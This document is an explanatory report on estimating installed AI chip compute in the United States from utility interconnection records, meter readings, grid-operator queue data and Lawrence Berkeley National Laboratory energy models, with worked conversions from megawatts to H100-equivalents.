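# Estimating installed AI compute from utility filings and official energy statistics

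## What electricity records measure and what installed AI compute means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized chips in data centers, which are buildings that house large computer systems. The biggest data centers draw as much power as a city. Before one can open, a utility has to plan for it, sign a contract, build the connection and install a meter, and each step leaves a record. Researchers and governments can use these records to estimate roughly how many AI chips are in place, and from that how much computing capacity a company or country has.

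The main advantage of utility records for a government is that they already exist. Chip counts are hard to get by asking. Companies that design and deploy their own AI chips rarely disclose how many they have installed, according to Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the latest national study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a federal research center. A new official survey requires months of approvals before a federal agency can start it, and companies may not respond. When the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, piloted a survey of 50 data centers, it got 9 responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). A utility, by contrast, cannot serve a very large customer without paperwork, even if the AI company is unwilling to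 share information. The drawback is that this paperwork was not designed to count chips, so estimating chip counts from it takes several steps.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity at a given moment. Its unit is the watt. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power added up over time, and utilities bill for it in kilowatt-hours or megawatt-hours (MWh). A data center that draws 100 MW without a break for a year of 8,760 hours uses

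100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh.

The Congressional Research Service reckons that 100 MW is enough for about 80,000 American households.

Dividing a yearly energy total by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power, but not how the draw varied. A site that used 876,000 MWh in a year averaged 100 MW, but it could have drawn a steady 100 MW, or 200 MW for half the year before shutting down. National totals have the same limitation. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers used 192 million MWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is an average of about 22 GW, and the peak draw was certainly higher.

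A site must be able to power all its chips when they work at their hardest, so the number of chips most directly affects its maximum power. Energy use depends on both the number of chips and how busy they were.

### From the chip to the meter

An accelerator is a chip built or adapted for AI work. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google makes tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon makes Trainium chips. Accelerators sit in servers, computers that also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. A server's rated power is the maximum power draw its manufacturer specifies.

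A utility's meter records facility power, which is the site's IT power plus cooling, lighting and electrical losses. IT power covers the servers and the storage and networking equipment around them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has estimated these quantities for a data center full of Nvidia's GB200 systems running at peak. For every 100 watts that the accelerators draw, the servers as a whole draw 153, all the IT equipment draws 174, and the facility draws about 244. The accelerators therefore account for roughly 41% of facility power. These estimates come largely from specifications and reference designs, so a real facility may differ, most of all in its cooling.

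The usual measure of the outermost layer is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility energy divided by IT energy over some period, often a year. A PUE of 1 means that all the energy reaches the IT equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an average of 1.09 across Google's data centers in 2025 and an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW and above, as reported by the Uptime Institute, an industry body. Peak PUE is the same ratio for maximum power, and it should be slightly higher than ordinary PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Without better evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. A facility with a maximum draw of 120 MW has 100 MW of IT power under the lower assumption and 86 MW under the higher one.

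Many records instead give interconnection capacity, which is the maximum power a site asks the utility or grid operator to be able to deliver. It covers IT equipment, cooling, and a design margin. A site's capacity utilization is its average power draw divided by its interconnection capacity. Smith and colleagues put this at around 50% for data centers today but warn that the evidence is poor. Operators keep capacity in reserve for equipment failures and maintenance, which lowers utilization. Epoch AI gives a higher range of 60–80% for the AI sites it tracks, but it divides by its own estimate of what each facility can draw rather than by the capacity the owner requested.

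Server utilization is a server's average computing load over a year, as a share of its maximum. It differs from a site's capacity utilization, which can be low because half the buildings are still empty, even if every server in the other half is running at full load.

### What counts as installed

Installed AI compute means the total computing capacity of AI chips that are in place and switched on, whether or not they are busy. This matches Smith and colleagues' use of "installed base" for the stock of switched-on equipment in data centers.

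Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so a count of them is a poor measure of capacity. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, one of the chips that dominated GPU shipments in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines it as the peak performance of one H100. In practice, Epoch AI compares chips on 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 can in theory perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second. A chip with twice that speed counts as two H100-equivalents.

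A data center's compute can grow faster than its power capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects that it will hold 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Compute would grow to about four and a half times its current level while power rose by two thirds, because newer chips do more work per watt. Converting megawatts into compute therefore requires knowing, or guessing, which generation of chip is drawing the power.

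Installed compute also differs from chips sold. Sales figures include chips still in transit, and cumulative sales include chips that have since been scrapped. Sales figures can also be unclear about where chips went. The shipment data behind the LBNL study assign the entire world supply of custom accelerators to the United States, because no data show how many went elsewhere. Smith and colleagues convert shipments to an installed base by assuming that an AI server lasts five years on average, and estimate that American data centers had 4.2 million servers with accelerators in 2024.

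Some chips have been delivered but have no power yet because the building, cooling or grid connection is not ready, so they add nothing to a meter reading. As a modeling convention, Epoch AI assumes a gap of one quarter between sale and deployment, which could be well off for a site whose grid connection is late.

Not all installed chips are in use at any given time. An idle server uses less electricity than a busy one but still draws power, about 20% of its rated maximum in the main LBNL scenario. In one of the LBNL projections for 2030, Smith and colleagues raised their assumptions about idle power and utilization for servers that run finished AI models for users, but kept the stock of equipment the same. Projected national data-center consumption rose by a fifth, from 649 to 782 million MWh, with no change in installed compute.

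### Who keeps the records

In the United States, utilities hold the most detailed records because they take connection requests, sign the contracts and read the meters. They treat customers above a certain size separately, as "large loads", but each utility sets its own threshold. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a review of how large customers get connected, reports thresholds of 1 MW at Portland General Electric in Oregon and 75 MW at utilities in Texas. The category also includes factories, cryptocurrency mines and charging depots for electric vehicles, so a large-load total doesn't isolate data centers, let alone AI.

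State utility commissions regulate what investor-owned utilities charge and, in many states, what they build. Each case before a commission has a docket, a public file of applications, testimony, data and orders. Utilities can keep some customer information in it confidential. Commissions can also order regular reporting. Georgia's commission requires Georgia Power to report on large loads every quarter, and North Carolina's requires Duke Energy to do so twice a year.

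A few kinds of document recur in utility filings. A load forecast is a utility's or grid operator's estimate of how much electricity its customers will need in future years. A resource plan lists the power plants, purchases and other measures the utility intends to use to meet that need. A large-load tariff is a published set of rates and conditions for very large customers, and it often includes terms that protect other customers if a large one uses less electricity than it requested or leaves early.

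In much of the country, regional grid operators run the high-voltage network and the wholesale electricity market for one or more states. PJM covers Virginia and other eastern states, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) covers most of Texas. They collect forecasts from their member utilities, and PJM adjusts the forecasts it receives. ERCOT publishes monthly figures on its load queue, the list of pending requests for large connections. Kahrl and Frick note that most utilities and transmission owners publish no comparable figures.

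The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets. As of early 2026, it had declined to write standard procedures for connecting large customers, though it had opened a proceeding on the question. The lack of a standard helps explain why the records vary so much from place to place. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes national and state electricity statistics. The national laboratories, including LBNL, mostly build models and surveys from data that others have collected.

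### One project, five stages

Suppose a developer wants to build a 500 MW AI campus. Kahrl and Frick describe the early stages of such a project as running "from inquiry to service request to service agreement". Connection and metering follow. The numbers below are invented unless a source is named.

A developer planning a 500 MW campus asks two utilities in neighboring states whether they could supply it. The two utilities' files then contain a combined 1,000 MW of inquiries, twice what the campus needs. Developers commonly approach several utilities to find out where they can build soonest, and usually pay little to do so (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection*).

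Some developers would pursue both applications, but this one files a single formal request for 500 MW of interconnection capacity, and the utility starts to study how the new load would affect its network. The queue lists 500 MW. The load forecast may differ, because utilities treat requests differently. Powell and colleagues cite a survey of 24 utilities in which 10 counted the full amount, 8 counted a reduced amount and 6 left requests out. California's energy commission has proposed counting 0% of an active application's capacity in its low forecast, 33% in the middle one and 50% in the high one, which would put the campus at 0, 165 or 250 MW.

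Then the developer signs an agreement for electric service. The California weights rise to 50%, 70% and 100%, so the middle forecast now includes 350 of the contracted 500 MW. Rules in Texas and Colorado exclude a large customer from certain planning forecasts until it has signed. Signing makes the project much more likely, but it can happen long before any computers arrive, and the accelerators the campus will use may not yet be on the market. American Transmission Company, which owns power lines in the Midwest, expects studies for a new load to take 6 to 18 months and construction to take 18 to 60 months if the line needs extending.

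Two years later the utility energizes the first part of the connection, which can carry 300 MW. By then, some of the buildings contain servers. Over the following year the meter records a peak of 130 MW and total consumption of 876,000 MWh, an average of 100 MW.

| Stage | Megawatts on record | What it indicates about chips in place |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 1,000, across two utilities | Nothing |
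| Formal request | 500 in the queue; 165 in a middle forecast | Nothing |
| Signed agreement | 500 in the contract; 350 in a middle forecast | Nothing yet; a possible future maximum |
| Energized connection | 300 | An upper limit on what grid power can run |
| Metered load | 130 at peak; 100 on average | Equipment that is actually drawing power |

Only the last two rows are relevant to installed compute, and the meter reading is a much better guide than the other. With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, a peak of 130 MW implies the IT equipment was drawing between 93 and 108 MW. An estimate based on the 500 MW in the contract would be several times too high.

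The real figures for Texas show the same pattern. In April 2026 ERCOT (2026) counted 445.8 GW of large-load applications for connection by 2033. Of these, 321 GW had no studies submitted, 93.7 GW were under review and 22 GW had met the study requirements. Another 3.2 GW had approval to energize but were not operating, and 5.9 GW, a little over 1% of the total, were observed running. Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that by August the requests had grown to an estimated 474 GW and the governor had called for an audit of the data centers among them.

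The 5.9 GW "observed running" figure is the sum of each customer's highest draw ever, whenever that occurred. For June, ERCOT (2026) also reported the sum of each customer's highest draw within the month, which was 3,966 MW, compared with 8,926 MW approved to energize. Neither sum measures how much the customers drew at the same moment or on average.

A utility's meter also misses power that a campus generates on site, known as behind-the-meter generation. If the imaginary campus drew 50 MW from its own gas turbines at its peak, the utility would record only 80 MW of the 130 MW demand. An analyst who had only that reading would underestimate the number of chips. Kahrl and Frick note that grid operators have historically had little ability to monitor such generation.

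## Converting megawatts and megawatt-hours into accelerators

Electricity records come in two units, and each needs its own method of counting chips. A permit or contract usually gives megawatts, the most that a site can draw. The capacity route divides that figure by the maximum power of one chip plus its share of the supporting equipment, which gives the number of chips the site can hold. An annual statistic gives megawatt-hours, which the energy route combines with a server's power draw when busy, its draw when idle, and its utilization.

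### The capacity route

Epoch AI has published a version of this method that relies mostly on public inputs:

IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE

Chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Server overhead is a server's total power divided by the power of its accelerators. IT overhead is the power of all IT equipment divided by the power of the AI servers, so it accounts for storage and for network switches outside the servers. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip, after consulting experts and looking at an Nvidia reference design.

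Take a site that can draw 100 MW, belongs to one of the largest cloud companies and contains only H100s. A peak PUE of 1.2 leaves 83.3 MW of IT power. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 W in Nvidia's *H100 Datasheet*, and its standard eight-chip server at about 10.2 kW in Nvidia's *DGX H100 Datasheet*. That is 1,275 W of server power per chip, a server overhead of 1.82. Multiplying by the IT overhead gives 1,454 W, so the site can hold

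83.3 MW ÷ 1,454 W ≈ 57,000 H100s.

The same site could instead hold GB200 NVL72 racks, each with 72 chips from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts server power at 1,833 W per chip, or 2,090 W with the IT overhead, which is 1.74 times the power of the chip alone. The site can hold about 40,000 of these chips. Nvidia lists a rack's 8-bit performance as 720 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second), so the listed figure per chip is 10 petaFLOPS, and the figure in ordinary use is 5. Each chip then counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents and the site as about 101,000. This is about 75% more compute than before, from fewer chips.

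The factor of 1.74 is too low for the H100, whose servers use relatively more power on everything other than the accelerators. Using it would give an estimate of 68,000 chips, about a fifth too many. Epoch AI takes overheads for Nvidia chips from data sheets and applies 1.74 to other companies' chips, for which it has less information.

Nvidia's design for large GB200 clusters provides a rough check on the 2,090 W figure. *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* says each "scalable unit" needs 1.2 MW, and a summary of the design, *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD GB200 Reference Architecture*, lists eight racks per unit. That works out to 576 chips per unit and 2,083 W per chip. This very close match is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI based its overhead partly on Nvidia's reference design.

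Misreading Nvidia's data sheets can double an estimate in two ways. Headline performance figures usually assume sparsity, a mode that skips some calculations involving zeros and that most AI work doesn't use. The H100's advertised 3,958 trillion operations a second falls to 1,979 trillion without sparsity, and the GB200 figure also needs halving. The name "GB200" can also cause double counting because it strictly refers to a module with two Blackwell chips, so a GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 modules and 72 chips. Epoch AI has found that people who report "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 individual chips, but it cross-checks each case.

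### What moves the answer

The next table repeats the calculation for other hardware, using server power and performance figures from Epoch AI and, for the DGX B200 server, from Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2024). Every row assumes 100 MW of facility power, a peak PUE of 1.2 and no ordinary servers.

| Hardware | IT power per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,454 W | 57,000 | 57,000 |
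| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 96,000 | 63,000 |
| Google TPUs, version 5 and later | varies | varies | 84,000 |
| Nvidia B200 in DGX servers | 2,038 W | 41,000 | 93,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,216 W | 38,000 | 95,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 40,000 | 101,000 |

A newer chip can provide fewer H100-equivalents per megawatt than its predecessor. The GB300 needs about 6% more power per chip than the earlier GB200, but Nvidia lists the same 8-bit performance for a rack of either. The GB300 improves on 4-bit arithmetic, where performance without sparsity is 50% higher, but H100-equivalents don't include this gain. The omission matters more for inference (running finished models for users) than for training (the computation that produces a model). Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers, while inference more often uses 4-bit formats.

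Power per chip also varies with server design within a generation. In its *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for the B300, Nvidia budgets about 56 kW for a rack of four eight-chip servers, or 1,750 W per chip before IT overhead. A chip of the same generation in a GB300 rack takes 1,944 W.

Utility records rarely list the chip, so the analyst has to infer it. Epoch AI does this from the owner and the date, using its estimates of which company bought what. It assumes that a Google data center operating in early 2026 holds a mixture of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs, and that a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025 holds B200s. This method is reasonable for a building that opened all at once, but it will be less reliable for an older campus where the owner has replaced some servers, since the replacement may not have changed the power limit.

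PUE has a smaller effect. With a peak PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.2, IT power falls to 71.4 MW and every figure in the table falls by a seventh, so the site would hold 49,000 H100s, or GB200s equivalent to 86,000 H100s. Nvidia's breakdown of a 100 MW site leaves only 60 MW for AI, after subtracting 20 MW for facility overhead, 10 MW for losses in the racks, and 10 MW for failures, restarts and time spent saving work. The last 10 MW should be included when counting chips, because a chip that is restarting is still installed. Subtracting only the facility overhead leaves 80 MW, equivalent to a PUE of 1.25, which is close to Epoch AI's default.

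The IT overhead figure of 1.14 is uncertain. Epoch AI uses a 90% range of 1.00 to 1.35 in its estimates of AI companies' computing capacity. Over that range, the H100 site could hold between 48,000 chips (at 1.35) and 65,000 (at 1.00).

The standard formula also has no term for the share of IT power that serves AI. A site built for AI may have almost no other servers, but a cloud company's campus can also run search, email and storage. The accelerator count is proportional to AI's share, so if 30% of the IT power goes to ordinary servers and their networks, 57,000 H100s become 40,000. An outsider will often have no good evidence on this share. If the less favorable assumptions are combined (a peak PUE of 1.4, 70% of IT power for AI and only H100s), the 100 MW site has 34,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the GB200 figure.

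These estimates assume that "100 MW" means facility power. Developers often quote IT power instead, in which case the same site would hold 69,000 H100s, or GB200s equivalent to 121,000 H100s. Utilities face the same ambiguity. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) quotes an employee of a Virginia utility who asked "how much demand is that really?" about a facility that claims to be 100 MW.

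Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it was using about 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this is probably IT power, but gives a 10% chance that it is facility power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. It splits the added megawatts according to how many of each chip Nvidia sold and how much power each needs. Assuming a longer delay gives more H100s and fewer Blackwell chips, and therefore less compute.

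The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing is encouragingly close, at 1.64 million. OpenAI's suppliers and main type of chip are known, so the interval should be wider for an unidentified customer in a utility filing.

### How much power servers actually draw

The capacity route divides by rated power, which is sensible for a site's design capacity because engineers usually plan for the rated maximum. But the available measurements suggest that real servers draw less than their rated power, and if so, rated power is the wrong divisor for a meter reading.

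The most detailed public test is in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024). The team ran several jobs on one server with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and recorded its power at the rack. Two jobs trained ResNet, an image classifier, with different batch sizes (the number of images processed together). Another trained Llama 2, a language model, to answer questions about pictures. As a control, the team ran stress tests designed to push the GPUs, and then the GPUs and CPUs together, as hard as possible.

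| Job | Median power | Share of the 10.2 kW rating | Average GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% | – |
| ResNet, batches of 512 | 4.68 kW | 46% | 36% |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 | 6.26 kW | 61% | 77% |
| Llama 2 | 7.92 kW | 78% | 93% |
| GPU stress test | 7.97 kW | 78% | 100% |
| GPU and processor stress test | 8.43 kW | 83% | 100% |

The highest reading in any test was 8.48 kW, 17% below the server's rated power. Rated power is usually the sum of every component's maximum, and it is hard to make all the components reach their maximum at once, even on purpose. In ordinary training, the chips also spend time waiting for data or for results from one another.

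A job that draws less power can still use more energy. The two ResNet jobs did the same task on the same machine, but the one with small batches drew less power and used about four times as much energy (123 kWh against 30 kWh) because it took over 26 hours rather than about 5.

One server can't represent a data center, so Newkirk and colleagues added records from the public MLPerf benchmark, covering jobs that the cloud provider Sustainable Metal Cloud ran on 1, 8 and 64 servers. According to Firmus' *Global leadership*, an account of the same results, the engineers measured each server's consumption at the power shelves of racks whose equipment is immersed in liquid. The combined dataset has nine jobs and 116,646 readings. Average power per server ranged from 4.6 to 7.79 kW across the jobs, or at most 76% of the rating. The highest single reading was 8.76 kW, or 86%.

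The largest job used only 512 chips, while commercial clusters have tens of thousands. Some benchmark runs lasted only a few minutes, so startup and shutdown took up a noticeable part of the time. The Brookhaven readings were at least a minute apart and could have missed short spikes. But the 64-server run of GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, lasted nearly an hour and averaged 7.67 kW per server, about the same as Llama 2 on one server, so scale made little difference to power per server over the range that Newkirk and colleagues could test.

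They also tested how well an analyst could predict a job's energy use from its duration. Assuming that each server drew its rated power gave an average error of 37%. Counting only the rated power of the accelerators gave 27%. A statistical model with different settings for language and image models brought the error down to about 11%:

Average power = idle power + *b* × log(*x*) ÷ (*a* + log(*x*))

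Here *x* is the number of operations each server performs in one training step, and *a* and *b* are fitted to the measurements. Power rises with *x* and then levels off. The model's error was about 5% on four other jobs that were not used to fit it. The model is of limited use for counting chips from utility records because people outside the company seldom know *x*.

Assuming rated power overestimates energy use when the number of chips is known, and underestimates the number of chips when energy use is known. For 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, the model by Newkirk and colleagues predicts about 49 GWh, compared with 68 GWh at rated power. An analyst who started from a metered 49 GWh and assumed rated power would estimate only about 14,400 chips.

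The same correction applies to a metered peak. If a site full of H100s has a recorded maximum of 100 MW, the 57,000 from the capacity route is probably too low. It rises to 69,000 if every server was drawing 83% of its rating, as in the stress test, and to 75,000 at 76%, the highest average in training. (This assumes that networking and cooling power fall in step, which is only roughly true.)

Operators can also use the gap between rated and actual power to install more servers. The Brookhaven racks had 70 kW of power for five servers, and Latif and colleagues calculated that a sixth would fit without reducing the planned safety margin. Nvidia now sells software that shifts unused power between racks. In tests with inference jobs, Nvidia reduced the power set aside for each GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kW without losing output, which would allow 39% more racks. In the 100 MW example, 40,000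 chips would become about 55,000, equivalent to about 140,000 H100s. For the newer Vera Rubin racks, the power set aside fell from 136 to 101 kW, which would allow 35% more racks. Part of the software is still a developer preview, so it may have had little effect on existing sites. As operators adopt it, dividing capacity by rated power will increasingly undercount chips.

### Measurements of Blackwell servers

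There is much less public data on the B200 generation, which now matters most. ServeTheHome's *ASRock Rack 8U8X-GNR2 SYN B200 Review* reports that a server with eight B200s drew just over 2.9 kW at idle and just over 12.5 kW at maximum load. Nvidia's own eight-B200 server is rated at about 14.3 kW. If that rating is a fair comparison for another manufacturer's machine, idle power was 20% of the rating and maximum power 87%, both slightly higher than for the H100 server at Brookhaven. The review covers only one server and doesn't describe the load in detail, but it notes that peaks may be well below 12.5 kW when memory speed limits the work.

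In a more systematic study, *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) measured the power of B200 and B300 chips, but not the rest of the server, on several AI tasks at the University of Chicago. They read the power of one chip in each eight-chip server 20 times a second. At the settings that gave the most output, average power ranged from 36% to 97% of the chip's rating. The highest figures came from a large vision transformer, an image network with the same basic design as a language model. Both chips drew 95–97% of their rated power when running it and 92–93% when training it. On ConvNeXt, another image network, the B200 drew 76% and the B300 drew 36%.

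The gap seems to depend on how the software divides the work, because many small operations leave the chip idle between them more than a few very large ones do. Zand and colleagues could not tell whether the idle time came from launching each operation or from immature software for the B300. If the software is the cause, the same chips could draw noticeably more power after an update. The paper reports no power readings for language models, so its results can't establish the right figure for a typical AI data center, but they make it unwise to treat any single percentage as a property of the chip.

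Better data exist but are not public. *NVIDIA HGX B300 Benchmarking for AI Infrastructure*, by the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights, describes a test of an eight-chip B300 server with power measured at the wall, but the results are available only to the firm's customers.

### The energy route

For a yearly total in megawatt-hours, the usual method is the one LBNL developed for its national studies. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power as

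Average power = (operating power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

Operating power is the draw of a busy server. LBNL's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* sets it at 70% of rated power, with a range of 60–80%. The figure comes from an early version of the measurements by Newkirk and colleagues, in which H100 servers averaged 74% during training. The LBNL team lowered this to 70% because some commercial jobs would not keep the hardware fully busy. While preparing the report, Smith told the trade publication Data Center Knowledge that the team had been assuming 100% and was considering 80%. Smith and colleagues kept 70% in the 2026 update, citing reliable measurements. Those measurements were all of H100s, but the update also applies the figure to Blackwell chips, TPUs and Trainium.

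The main LBNL scenario, with idle power at 20% of the rating, sets utilization at 80% for training. For inference, utilization rises over time and reaches 20% in 2030. With the 2030 values, average power as a share of rated power is

Training: (70% × 0.8) + (20% × 0.2) = 60%

Inference: (70% × 0.2) + (20% × 0.8) = 30%

An H100 has a rated server power of 1,275 W, so it averages 765 W in training and about 383 W in inference. One megawatt of average server power therefore corresponds to about 1,300 H100s if they are training models and 2,600 if they are serving users. The meter reading would be the same in both cases, so this factor of two would remain even if the chip, PUE and energy consumption were known exactly.

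The inference figure is much weaker than the other because it depends heavily on assumptions with little data behind them. The table gives the number of H100s per megawatt of average server power under several combinations of assumptions, all with operating power at 70%.

| Case | Utilization | Idle power | Average power (share of rating) | H100s per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 20% | 60% | 1,300 |
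| Inference, 2024 report | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2,000 |
| Inference, 2026 update, main case for 2030 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 2,600 |
| Inference, 2026 update, high-energy case for 2030 | 30% | 30% | 42% | 1,900 |
| Inference with the highest idle power experts proposed | 20% | 50% | 54% | 1,500 |

In its 2024 report, LBNL assumed 40% utilization for inference. Several industry experts then told the researchers that this was much too high, because companies install enough servers for peak demand and many sit mostly idle for the rest of the day. Smith and colleagues cut the figure to that of ordinary servers in corporate data centers, which alone raises the number of inference chips per megawatt by a third. They acknowledge that there is still no verifiable data on typical inference utilization, and that the original figures, including 80% for training, also came from conversations. A plausible error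 in the training figure matters less. Changing it to 75% or 85%, the range they consider, changes the chip count by only about 4%.

Experts disagree about how much of its rated power an AI server draws at idle. The 20% figure rests on the Brookhaven server, which drew 18%, and the B200 server that ServeTheHome tested was close to that. But some industry experts told LBNL that idle power could reach 50% in commercial AI data centers, especially those that must answer users quickly. Operators can change a server's power settings to keep it ready to respond, which makes it use more electricity while waiting. LBNL asked a hardware architect at a large semiconductor manufacturer, who supported 20% but could not confirm that it would hold once customers had installed the machines and chosen their own settings.

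The two sides may both be right, but about different machines. A bench test shows what a server can do when idle, while the dispute is about how companies run their servers. A few months of metered data from a commercial inference site would probably resolve it, but more laboratory tests would not. If idle power were 50%, an inference server would average 54% of its rating, not far below a training server, and most of the factor of two would disappear.

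Newer chips also use a fair amount of power when idle. ServeTheHome's *ASUS XA NB3I-E12 Review* puts the idle power of a B300 at around 180 W, compared with about 140 W for the B200s in the site's other test. That is 14–16% of the chips' rated power, excluding fans, memory and network cards.

The formula simplifies by treating a server as either busy or idle, so power rises in a straight line with utilization. The measurements suggest that power rises faster at first and then flattens. With small batches, the Brookhaven server's accelerators averaged 36% utilization, for which the formula gives 3.9 kW, but the server drew 4.68 kW. The comparison is loose because the GPU utilization reported by monitoring software is not quite the same as LBNL's share of maximum computing. Still, if inference servers spend most of their time lightly loaded and not fully idle, they will draw more power than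 the formula predicts, and the formula will overestimate the number of chips.

Most records cover a mixture of training and inference. Smith and colleagues, using data from the research firm Omdia, assume that training accounted for about 35% of AI server power in 2024 and will account for roughly 20% in 2030. With the 2030 split, overall utilization is 32%, average power is 36% of the rating, and a megawatt corresponds to about 2,200 H100s. This national average is of little help in estimating a single campus, which might be used almost entirely for training.

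### Comparing a site's peak with its average

When a utility records both peak draw and total energy, we can estimate the number of accelerators from each and compare the results. Suppose the imaginary campus from the previous section, with a peak of 130 MW and an average of 100 MW, uses only H100s as accelerators.

Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for American facilities that serve AI. Dividing the 100 MW by this and by the IT overhead of 1.14 leaves an average of 76.6 MW for the servers. Under the LBNL assumptions, that is enough for about 100,000 chips if the campus is training models, or 200,000 if it is only running inference.

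Peak demand helps to choose between 100,000 and 200,000 H100s. Dividing the 130 MW peak by a peak PUE of 1.2 and the same IT overhead leaves 95 MW for the servers. That is 74% of rated power for 100,000 H100s, in line with what Newkirk and colleagues measured in training. For 200,000 it is 37%, which would mean that about a third of the servers were busy at the peak and the rest idle. That would be surprising, since companies size their inference fleets for the busiest times, so the lower count is more plausible.

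The LBNL values imply that average server power should be about 86% of the peak at a site devoted to training, and about 43% at an inference site where all the servers are busy at the busiest time. These figures follow from the assumptions above and are not measurements of real sites. A mixed site would fall in between. Idle power of 50% would raise the inference figure to 77%, making the two kinds of site hard to tell apart. A campus that added servers during the year would also have a low average relative to its peak, whatever the servers were doing, so the comparison works best once a site has stopped growing.

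## Government-commissioned models: the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reports

The energy route requires a yearly energy total, and the best-known one for the United States comes from LBNL. LBNL calculates its totals from sales of servers and chips, not from utility meters, so applying the previous section's formulas to them would not give independent evidence of the number of accelerators in the country.

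### What Congress asked for

LBNL researchers wrote their first report to Congress on data-center energy in 2007 and a second in 2016. The Energy Act of 2020 gave the Department of Energy four years to publish an update. The request, now in the U.S. Code's *Energy efficiency for data center buildings*, covers a comparison of the 2016 projections with data for 2015 to 2019; the effects of cloud computing, mobile devices, social media and "big data"; an evaluation of water use; and projections to fiscal year 2025. It does not mention AI or require a count of chips.

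LBNL published the update on December 19, 2024, eight days before the deadline. By then AI had become the main reason for interest in the subject, so the team modeled AI servers separately and extended the projections to 2028. The team also recommended publishing new editions much more often. The next edition, by Smith and colleagues, came out in June 2026 but is titled "2025 Update" because its data run to late 2025.

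The government relies on a model because it has little data on actual electricity use. Few data centers answered the federal pilot survey, and LBNL found that very few companies report how much electricity their data centers use. Almost none report it alongside details of their computing equipment.

The LBNL team chose a "bottom-up" method, which adds up individual pieces of equipment. The main alternatives start from measured totals or extend an earlier estimate into the future. According to LBNL, one advantage of the bottom-up method is that it excludes projects that haven't yet chosen a power provider, which can inflate utility forecasts. But it does so by not using utility records at all, so it can't be used to infer what those records contain.

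### From shipments to terawatt-hours

The model has four steps:

Installed base = last year's installed base + this year's shipments − this year's retirements

Retirements = shipments *L* years earlier, where *L* is the assumed service life

IT electricity = installed base × average power × 8,760 hours, summed over all types of equipment

Total electricity = IT electricity × PUE

If servers last five years, the installed base at the end of 2024 is everything shipped from 2020 to 2024. For example, if shipments in those years were 100,000, 200,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 800,000 servers, the installed base would be 1.9 million. Shortening the life to four years would remove only the first 100,000, because most of the stock is new when sales grow this fast.

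Electricity use can be calculated from the number of servers and their average power draw. For example, a million eight-GPU servers that draw an average of 4 kW each would use 35 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a million MWh). Multiplying by LBNL's average PUE of 1.145 for AI facilities gives 40 TWh.

LBNL buys its shipment figures from the International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. Omdia, a competitor of IDC, supplies details such as how many accelerators go into each server. Average power comes from the formula and measurements described in the previous section. To estimate PUE, LBNL simulates cooling systems in different climates and assumes that they work as designed, though it concedes they rarely do.

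The model counts a server as installed in the year it ships, even if its building has no grid connection, so a large backlog of unpowered chips would make it overstate both installed compute and electricity use.

### The 2024 results

LBNL estimated that American data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4% of the country's electricity use. Servers used nearly 100 TWh of the 2023 total, excluding cooling and other overheads. Servers with GPUs used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. For 2028, LBNL projected that data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7% to 12.0% of national consumption.

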